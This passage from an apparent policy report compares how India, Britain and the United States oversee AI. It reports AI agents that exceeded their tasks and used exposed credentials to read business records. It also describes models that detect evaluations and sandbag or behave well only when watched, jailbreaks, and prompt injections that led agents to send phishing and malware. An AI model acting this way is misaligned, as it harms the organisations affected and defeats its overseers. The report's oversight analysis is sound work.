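Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) describes guidelines for AI security audits that the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued on 4 November 2026. Government bodies and private companies must report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In within six hours. They must also class every AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, based on how severe an incident would be, how independently the system acts, how sensitive the data are and whether the organisation could recover them. Audits should cover nine domains, including bias and fairness, privacy and the ability to explain decisions.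 Companies must keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all AI components, so that investigators can reconstruct the order of events.

The legal force of CERT-In's guidelines is uncertain. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) pointed out that they do not name the legal provision behind them, a start date or a consequence for organisations that ignore them. However, CERT-In did not exempt small firms with high-risk or critical systems.

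According to the law firm JSA (2026), the Information Technology Act lets CERT-In issue both directions and guidelines. CERT-In's 2022 directions already required organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, so those two duties have a firm basis when an AI incident is also a cybersecurity incident. The risk classes and the nine-part audit look more like strong advice. CERT-In's earlier 2026 blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks also had no rule-making provision behind it, according to Mondaq.

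Unlike the institute, CERT-In has a visible record of operations. It has run cybersecurity exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations and launched an AI security certification for professionals, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026).

Even so, CERT-In depends on developers for some of what it knows. On 15 October 2026 it published an advisory about AI agents that had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. Several model providers had told CERT-In that their own agents did this during research and evaluation, going beyond their assigned tasks. The agents used exposed credentials to read business records, some of which contained personal data. CERT-In found other attacks itself, in which criminals used open-source AI tools. But none of the organisations affected by the providers' agents had noticed, so CERT-In might never have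 learned of those incidents if the providers had not chosen to report them.

### The design of the incident database

CERT-In's channel is for security, but the drafting committee wanted a national database for AI harms of every kind, because India lacks data on what goes wrong, how often and why. It proposed a central system that could query smaller databases run by sector regulators or other authorised bodies. The databases would share a schema, with the same fields in the same format, so that an analyst could compare a hospital's report with a bank's. TEC has already drafted a schema for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure.

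Companies, public bodies and individuals could submit reports. The committee wanted reporting to be confidential and free from the threat of penalties. CERT-In's existing channels would help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. An expanded version of the database would hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports, and policymakers would use their findings to classify risks and strengthen oversight.

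The committee left unclear what counts as an incident. The main text uses the OECD's definition, which requires an AI system to have led to harm, while the glossary includes unexpected behaviour that could cause harm. The choice of definition determines whether companies should report near misses, which often provide lessons without anyone being harmed.

A more serious problem is who runs the local databases. If the RBI runs the one for finance, banks would be reporting their mistakes to the authority that can punish them. The United States avoids this problem in aviation by having NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, collect their voluntary safety reports. India could do something similar, because the Guidelines allow an authorised body other than the regulator to keep a local database. Alternatively, the RBI could promise leniency. In 2025, an RBI committee recommended tolerance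 for first-time or one-off AI failures, but banks would need to know in advance which failures qualified.

In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, Raju and Ravindran (2025) proposed a stricter system. It would also use a federated database, but an independent ombudsman would oversee it. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and users of high-risk public AI systems, and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Software would also collect incidents from news articles and legal documents. Regulators could fine those responsible or have a system shut down. The Guidelines that Ravindran's committee wrote appeared within weeks of this paper, so the committee had an alternative to the voluntary system.

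Voluntary reporting may bring in more candid accounts, but mainly from firms that already take safety seriously. A mandatory system covers the other firms, at least on paper, but firms that expect a fine will describe an incident as narrowly as they can. Raju and Ravindran's automatic collection would help with both problems because it does not depend on a company's willingness to report. I would make reporting compulsory for serious harm, and voluntary and free of penalties for near misses.

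In February 2026, the government still listed preparing the incident database as a short-term task and operating it as a medium-term one. The database does not appear to have launched since. The main addition after February is CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule for AI-related security incidents.

### A hypothetical case: 600 wrongly refused loans

Suppose a bank in Pune screens loan applications with the model made by Corvane, the hypothetical company from the earlier sections. Marathi names often have several English spellings, and the model treats a mismatch between two documents as a sign of fraud. In three months, the bank wrongly refuses loans to 600 people. One of them is Sunita Jadhav, who wanted to buy two sewing machines for her shop.

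The drafting committee wanted every organisation that deploys AI to have a complaints channel in several languages, separate from the incident database. Sunita complains to the bank, which can check her documents and approve the loan. The other 599 people gain nothing unless somebody at the bank looks for a pattern.

An employee does look and finds the fault. Under the planned system, the bank could report it to the finance database, giving the model's version, the kind of harm and the number of people affected. The Guidelines would not require it to do so. Sunita could submit a report too, but she knows only that the bank refused her and may not know that an AI system was involved.

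The national database then finds similar reports from an insurer and a hospital that use the same model. This step justifies the whole project, because none of the three organisations could have seen alone that they shared a fault. The database can match the reports only if all three reported the fault and named the model in the same field.

CERT-In would probably not be involved. Nobody broke into a system or stole data, so the refusals are unlikely to count as a security incident, even though CERT-In's audits cover bias. If somebody had tampered with the model's training data to cause the refusals, the bank would have to report it within six hours.

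The RBI can examine how the bank used the model. It could also ask the AI Safety Institute to submit the same application twice, changing only the spelling of the name, and compare the scores. With the bank's help, the institute could run this test without access to the model's internals. It would need Corvane's cooperation, which it cannot compel, to find out why the model behaves this way and whether a correction would cause other errors.

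If the test confirms the fault, the RBI can order the bank to stop using the model, but it cannot give orders to Corvane or the hospital. The table shows who could do what in this case.

| Body | Receives a report | Can investigate | Can order a remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank | Yes, Sunita's complaint | Yes, its own decisions | Only for its own decisions |
| RBI | Yes, if it runs the finance database | Yes, the bank | Yes, against the bank |
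| National incident database | Yes, once it exists | No, but analysts can find patterns | No |
| CERT-In | Only if it is a security incident | Only if it is a security incident | Only on security |
| AI Safety Institute | No formal role yet | Only with the bank's or Corvane's cooperation | No |
| AIGEG and TPEC | Analysis drawn from the reports | No | No |

Finally, the TPEC could advise the AIGEG that the fault affects several sectors, and the AIGEG could issue a guideline asking organisations to test their models on variant spellings. Banks would have to comply only if the RBI turned the guideline into a rule, and the hospital only if a health authority did the same.

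## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

The British institute was testing unreleased models by 2024, but the present coordination body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, dates only from July 2026. India, by contrast, set up its coordination group before it had a working laboratory. The British institute is still much better known than the Taskforce. It has the money, staff and access to models that India's institute lacks, but no more legal power over developers than India's has.

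### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models with £100 million in initial funding, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The taskforce hired researchers from AI companies and universities. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair.

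Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, gave the institute its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the official announcement, republished by the trade association ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications. Kyle wanted more work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

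Parliament has never passed a law establishing the institute. For most of its life it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), with no separate legal existence. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, split DSIT's functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. He needed only a written ministerial statement, which the leader of the House of Lords made on his behalf (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

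A prime minister can move, shrink or close the institute by statement. The advantage is speed, since Burnham could bring the testers close to his own office within days, whereas an Act of Parliament might have taken a year.

### Money, staff and computing power

The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, which matches DSIT's allocation for 2025/26. That annual sum is very roughly $85 million, about 35 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget for its whole safety programme. The institute can also mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

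The institute has priority access to a public programme of national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these facilities with other researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many chips its testers can use in a given week. The programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that started operating in July 2025.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Brundage and colleagues argued that governments struggle to hire and keep such people. The British record suggests that hiring them is possible, but keeping them is less certain. In mid-2026 the institute had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By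 late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had moved to a part-time role for personal reasons. These posts matter less for testing than the research leadership does, but three changes at the top in six months have reduced the institute's continuity.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

Suppose that Corvane, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, is about to release a model called Corvane-5.

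A test starts with an agreement. No British law obliges Corvane to offer its model, so the institute has to ask for it. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but these are statements of intent that neither side could enforce in court. The institute and the company settle the working terms of each test, such as the dates, the confidentiality rules and the version of the model, and the institute does not publish them.

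Corvane then gives the testers access, usually by letting them send queries to a near-final version of the model over a secure connection. The institute would also want a version without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability. It might ask for the model's chain of thought and for documents about its training. The institute reports that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, though each company decides how much to show.

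Next the institute chooses what to test. Its research covers seven areas:

- cyber misuse, or how much a model can help with attacks
- safeguards, or how well a developer's protections prevent misuse
- alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend
- control, or how people can oversee a model that is somewhat misaligned
- autonomy, including whether a model can do AI research or copy itself
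- human influence, or how a model could change people's views
- societal resilience, or how society can cope with AI in critical sectors

Testing before release has a deadline, so the institute would be unlikely to cover all seven for Corvane-5. It would probably start with the dangers that Corvane could still reduce before launch, such as help with cyberattacks and weak safeguards.

Much of the testing runs on Inspect, a software framework the institute wrote and released as open source in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks. The solver controls how the model works on them, for example by giving it a command line and letting it try one command after another. The scorer determines whether the model succeeded.

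One task for Corvane-5 might be to find a secret string of characters hidden in a small web server with a deliberate flaw. The solver gives the model its tools and a limit on how much text it may generate. The model probes the server, reads the replies and tries again until it submits an answer or reaches the limit. The scorer then compares the answer with the secret string. This all happens in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Inspect records every step so that a researcher can check whether a failure came from the model or from a broken tool.

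Because Inspect keeps the task separate from the model, the institute can run the same test on another developer's model by changing little more than the model's name. Other researchers can rerun any test the institute publishes. But a weak test is still weak when run in Inspect, and results depend on the settings. A model that fails under a tight limit on text may succeed when the limit is ten times higher, so a score means little unless the limit is reported with it. The institute also uses red-teamers, specialists who play the attacker and try to talk a model out of its safeguards in ways that a fixed list of tasks would miss.

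Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer. If its red-teamers got past Corvane-5's safeguards, Corvane could fix them and ask for another round of testing, delay the release, limit it to trusted customers, or go ahead without changes. The institute has said since it was founded that its tests do not certify a system as safe, but Corvane is free to mention in its launch documents that a government institute tested the model, and many readers will take that as certification.

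The institute publishes some results but shares others only with the developer and ministers, so the public sees less than the developer does. Private evaluators face a similar problem. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the Labour MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Under the AEF-1 conditions, the institute does well on expertise and choice of methods, but its access, time and freedom to publish depend on terms that outsiders cannot read.

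### What the tests have found

The institute's best-known measurement is the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, summarised results that the institute had published in May. They showed that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well above that trend. In December 2025 the institute had estimated a doubling time of about eight months.

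If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, it would grow from one hour to almost three in a year; if it doubles every five months, it would grow to more than five. A government can use such a trend to estimate roughly when models will be capable of a class of attack. The trend is less useful for predicting the damage those attacks would do, because nobody is defending a capture-the-flag exercise or a practice server.

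In April 2026 the institute ran a more realistic test, in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, attacked a simulated company network. The full attack took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

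With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly weakens the main finding, because an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once. A more important limitation is that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly defended organisations.

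The institute has also tested models' safeguards. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's protections for a range of harmful requests. They took about 10 minutes to find one for requests related to biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They eventually broke the protections of every system they tested. Developers can therefore make misuse much more laborious, and the improvement is decent evidence that testing safeguards is worthwhile, though it does not show how much the institute contributed.

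In the same report, the institute wrote that systems were "outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests" and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work, according to *AI Security Institute*, an encyclopedia entry. The second result is more worrying, because growing a culture takes much more than knowing the answer to an exam question.

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that complete access to a model's internals does not solve the problem. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of ability, or behave well on a test of alignment only while it thinks it is being watched. The institute therefore has to study the reliability of its own tests as well as the models.

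The institute's tests can also do harm. In July 2026 one test reached people outside the test environment, and the institute then stopped the work, investigated and tightened its controls.

### What the institute cannot do

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Byrne, states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". The institute cannot make a company hand over a model. It cannot block a release if it finds a serious danger, or fine a company that ignores its findings or conceals an incident. The committee stressed that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

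Suppose the institute concludes on a Friday that Corvane-5 can attack hospital networks, but Corvane considers its safeguards adequate and plans to release the model on Monday. The institute can argue with Corvane, warn ministers and help the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) prepare the hospitals, and ministers can call Corvane's chief executive. If Corvane releases the model anyway, existing regulators may be able to act against some British organisations that use it, but by then anyone can use it to attack a hospital.

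In October, Narayan told developers the government's position, which was not a regulatory order: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

The government's access to the most powerful models before release was uncertain in the autumn of 2026. On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent the past few weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The talks ran from a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. They seem to have succeeded, because Narayan confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The need for talks suggests that the government had no right of access.

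Rost judges accountability by three conditions, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: somebody can observe the conduct of those under oversight, a competent body can require them to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The institute partly meets the first condition as long as companies cooperate. It can ask companies to justify their conduct, but it cannot impose consequences.

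### The plans of 2026

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still has no law specifically on frontier AI, though proposals came quickly from September 2026.

| Date | Who | Proposal | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | Ministers | Powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks | Under study |
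| 12 October | Narayan | Reporting of near misses, and ways to learn from AI incidents | Details to follow |
| 19 October | Government | Amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Before the House of Lords, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow |
| 18 November | Commons committee | Measures on ten gaps, including model access, incident reporting and a power to stop deployment | Recommendations |
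| 30 November | Burnham | Four principles, including independent verification of developers' risk management | Opening position for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

The September idea, reported by Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, would come closest to a power to block a model. The October amendment had got further. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly covers the defences of essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented the amendment as a way to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them recurring.

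Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the bill's powers as much wider. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. Developers would come under these powers through their customers. If an electricity company ran its control room with Corvane-5, Corvane could count as a critical supplier even if it had no office in Britain. A Corvane chatbot with no customers in essential services would probably fall outside the bill.

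Smith objected to the procedure as well as the content. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could make substantial changes, so members had perhaps one day to examine it, which is a fair complaint about a power of this size. She also warned that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and would suffer if foreign companies withheld their models. She cited a finding by the Centre for the Governance of AI that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

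Those numbers are weaker evidence for her argument than they seem. Britain had no frontier AI law during the period, so such a law cannot explain the 7%, and the EU figure is only four percentage points higher. Data-protection rules, language or commercial priorities could account for much of both. Losing access is still a risk, because one withheld model could matter more than a dozen minor ones if attackers have it and British defenders do not.

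In November the committee's MPs still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. They also wanted measures that the amendment would not provide, including independent checks on developers' safety claims, controls on models that companies use only in-house, and protection for whistleblowers. Controls on in-house use matter because a rule that applied only to releases would not have brought Corvane's secret in-house version to the institute. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. The institute can test these models without permission, but nobody can withdraw them once copies have spread.

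Burnham's principles of 30 November overlap with the committee's list. He told MPs that people must be able to control AI at every level, that developers should report incidents rapidly, and that independent experts should check developers' work, possibly from inside the laboratories. The last idea resembles the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues proposed. His fourth principle is that AI should benefit humanity, which he said includes keeping powerful models away from bad actors. He offered all four as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill to make them British law.

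### Who coordinates and who advises

The AI Taskforce shares only its name with the taskforce of 2023. Burnham created it in July 2026 in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, as chair, reporting directly to the Prime Minister. Narayan leads the taskforce as minister and attends cabinet. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, became the senior official in charge in August.

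Unlike India's AIGEG, the taskforce has its own staff and can follow up decisions quickly, but it has the same mix of duties. The Cabinet Office described its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, with responsibility for spreading AI through the public sector, and Narayan later said it also led the work on resilience. The people who want hospitals to adopt AI quickly therefore also oversee the response to its dangers. How much attention safety receives depends a good deal on Narayan and Vallance.

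Enforcement stays with sector regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for banks and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data. Like their Indian counterparts, four of the main regulators have their own channel for coordination, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which was formed in 2020.

No one has yet settled who is responsible for serious incidents involving AI agents. In September the government announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a capability for responding to such incidents. In October the institute, the NCSC and the culture and digital department were still developing the plans. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the reason for a separate capability is that an incident with AI agents could spread faster and further than the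 emergencies governments prepare for.

Britain has no close equivalent of India's TPEC and relies on individual advisers instead. Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, when she left both full-time posts to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course". De Zoete, now one of the institute's directors, previously advised Sunak on AI. The institute's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning.

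This small circle gets technical advice to the Prime Minister quickly, and none of its members represents an industry association, whereas half of the TPEC's members do. But it leaves few people in a position to tell the Prime Minister that the institute is wrong.

The institute has no legal powers, and the clearest example of its role as adviser is its directors' letter of 29 November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could come to outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they saw "significant limitations"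 in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these would work on more powerful systems. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and published it.

### The new name and the price of voluntary access

Critics of the 2025 renaming, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that it ended the AI Security Institute's work on bias. The objection has substance, because the AI Security Institute would have the skills to find the bias in Corvane's lending model but little reason to look for it.

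On the other risks, the institute's scope narrowed less than its name suggests. In mid-2026 it still listed alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, and its letter to Burnham was about the loss of human control, the classic concern of AI safety.

The renaming also showed how much the institute depends on ministers. Kyle announced it days after Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and some critics saw it as a gesture towards the US government. Whatever his motive, he could change the institute's public purpose in a speech, and the next prime minister might want the institute to write fewer letters.

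Defenders reply that companies trust the institute because it is not a regulator and because it concentrates on security. They argue that a developer can show an unfinished model to testers who cannot fine it, and is more likely to share details of a dangerous ability with people used to handling secrets. The first reason is plausible. The security focus may have helped to keep companies' trust, but it did not win that trust in the first place, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already letting the institute test models before release in 2024, under its old name.

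The government also needs these companies to help defend its own systems. Two pilot programmes used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments, and Narayan announced an urgent extension in October. A government that relies on a developer's model to protect its pensions system will hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses the developer.

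*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Companies now give its staff access voluntarily and might show them less if the institute became the regulator. But as long as access is voluntary, the companies that most need testing can refuse it.

Parliament could separate testing from enforcement by giving the institute a legal right to test frontier models before release and leaving orders and fines to another authority. The institute's researchers would then not have to punish the engineers they work with. Companies would still share less than they do now if every finding went to the enforcer, so Parliament would have to specify which findings the institute must pass on. It would also have to plan for the possibility that a developer in California might choose not to release its models in Britain.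 That threat is more credible against a country without a frontier developer of its own than against the United States, where most of the companies are.

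## United States: the testing centre, the security agencies and the White House

The US government has not yet required developers to let it test frontier models, though it would run less risk than Britain of losing access to them if it did. A small centre in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with the developers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump also gave a large role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be before the government asks for early access, which developers may refuse.

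### The testing centre and its agreements

The centre is part of NIST, the standards agency, which develops measurements and technical guidance but cannot issue fines. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after an executive order by President Joe Biden. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025 but kept the institute. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

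OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the two older agreements continue in updated form. Lutnick had already made the centre the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

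The agreements let the centre test a model before and after its release. The later tests can catch changes to the model's configuration, such as a new tool or a loosened filter. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none.

Some tests can take place in classified settings. Suppose the centre wants to know whether Corvane-5, the hypothetical model from the previous section, could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. A good question would reveal which step is difficult, and only people who know the secret answer could mark the reply, so the test cannot run on Corvane's ordinary servers. The centre can look for such people in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), where it convenes experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the taskforce.

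By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret, because an evaluation could mean two days with a chatbot or two months with a model with its safeguards removed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The agreements also left out some frontier developers, and Meta was still not among the five developers with agreements in May 2026.

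### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It used 19 public and private benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models cost 35% less on average to reach a similar level of performance.

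The differences in security were much larger. In one test, the evaluators gave each model an ordinary job as an agent and planted malicious instructions in the material it worked with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

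These results are good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse at the time, but weaker evidence that the American models were safe. A determined attacker would try more than one common technique, and British testers eventually broke the protections of every system they examined.

The findings also suited the Trump administration, which had told the centre to evaluate Chinese models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. But DeepSeek publishes its trained models for download, so outside researchers can repeat at least the tests that used public benchmarks. They can't do this when the centre tests an unreleased model.

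### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following process for frontier models:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
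2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant and the director of CISA, but does not need their consent.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
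5. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Suppose Corvane-5 reaches the threshold. Corvane might let the NSA examine it for three weeks, then give it to an electricity company and a few banks so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and release it to the public a month later. The 30-day period therefore comes before the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so Corvane could offer four. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases.

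Corvane could also offer nothing. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models.

The order gives other agencies a range of work, most of it on defending computer systems.

| Agency | Main tasks under the order |
| --- | --- |
| NSA, part of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) | Develops the benchmark and the voluntary framework with the Treasury and CISA; its director sets the threshold |
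| Treasury | Shares the work on the benchmark and framework; forms a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes |
| CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security | Shares the work on the benchmark and framework; issues binding directives to protect civilian federal systems; helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools |
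| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice on the benchmark and framework |
| Office of Management and Budget | Looks for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

NIST has only an advisory role here, and the order does not mention its testing centre, although Lutnick had already made the centre the industry's main contact. This arrangement makes some sense, because the NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks than a civilian laboratory does. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The centre could still test it under its own agreements, which cover national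 security risks more generally.

The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in the order. The review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year.

Developers may feel less free to decline than the order suggests. According to the same analysis, the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives companies a reason to show the NSA a model before release rather than risk having to withdraw it later.

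On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It had met the order's deadline and was already discussing the next steps, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. But it did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or the date when companies would start using the framework, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

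### One agency head and the threshold

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process would have both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake.

The order is less clear on this point than the objection implies. It plainly gives the director the decision on the threshold, but for individual models it has developers approach "the Federal Government", without naming an agency. The NSA will probably be the one to answer them anyway, because few other agencies have staff who could run a classified cyber benchmark. The August framework may settle the matter, but it is not public.

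If the Federation is right about who decides, a testing error could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70, and Corvane-5 scores 68 because a tester allowed it too little time on each task. The government treats it as an ordinary model, and Corvane releases it. No outsider could rerun the test, and the first sign of the error might be an attack. The opposite mistake would do much less harm, since Corvane would at worst lend the government a fairly harmless model for 30 days.

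The director must consult other officials, which offers some protection against an eccentric threshold. But they all serve the same president, and the order does not require them to repeat any tests.

The NSA also has its own interest in the result. It breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and early access to a model that finds unknown flaws would help with both. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA might therefore prefer a low threshold that covers more models. A low threshold could be good for safety, but the NSA's interest gives developers a reason to wonder what it wants their models for. The order does provide for limits on how the government may use and disclose the models.

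The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These are laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The agencies would still make the final decision. In FedRAMP, a federal programme for cloud computing, outside assessors already check a service's security and government officials similarly decide whether to authorise its use. The extra step would take time and money, but the laboratories already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts.

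The laboratories would not depend on AI developers for income, because their contracts restrict outside work. This would avoid the conflict of interest that Kalkar and colleagues feared if AI companies chose their own evaluators. The laboratories would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. They would probably report that a tester had given Corvane-5 too little time, but they might be slower to report that their sponsor had chosen the wrong threshold.

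Even so, the proposal would be better than having a single agency check itself. The US centre could add another check by rerunning a sample of the tests, since it belongs to a different department and can already work in classified settings.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish its criteria for trusted partners. This is easier to support, because publishing them would not help anyone attack a computer. A security company that got Corvane-5 a month before its rivals would have a large commercial advantage, and nobody can currently tell why the government and Corvane picked one company over another.

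### The case for secrecy

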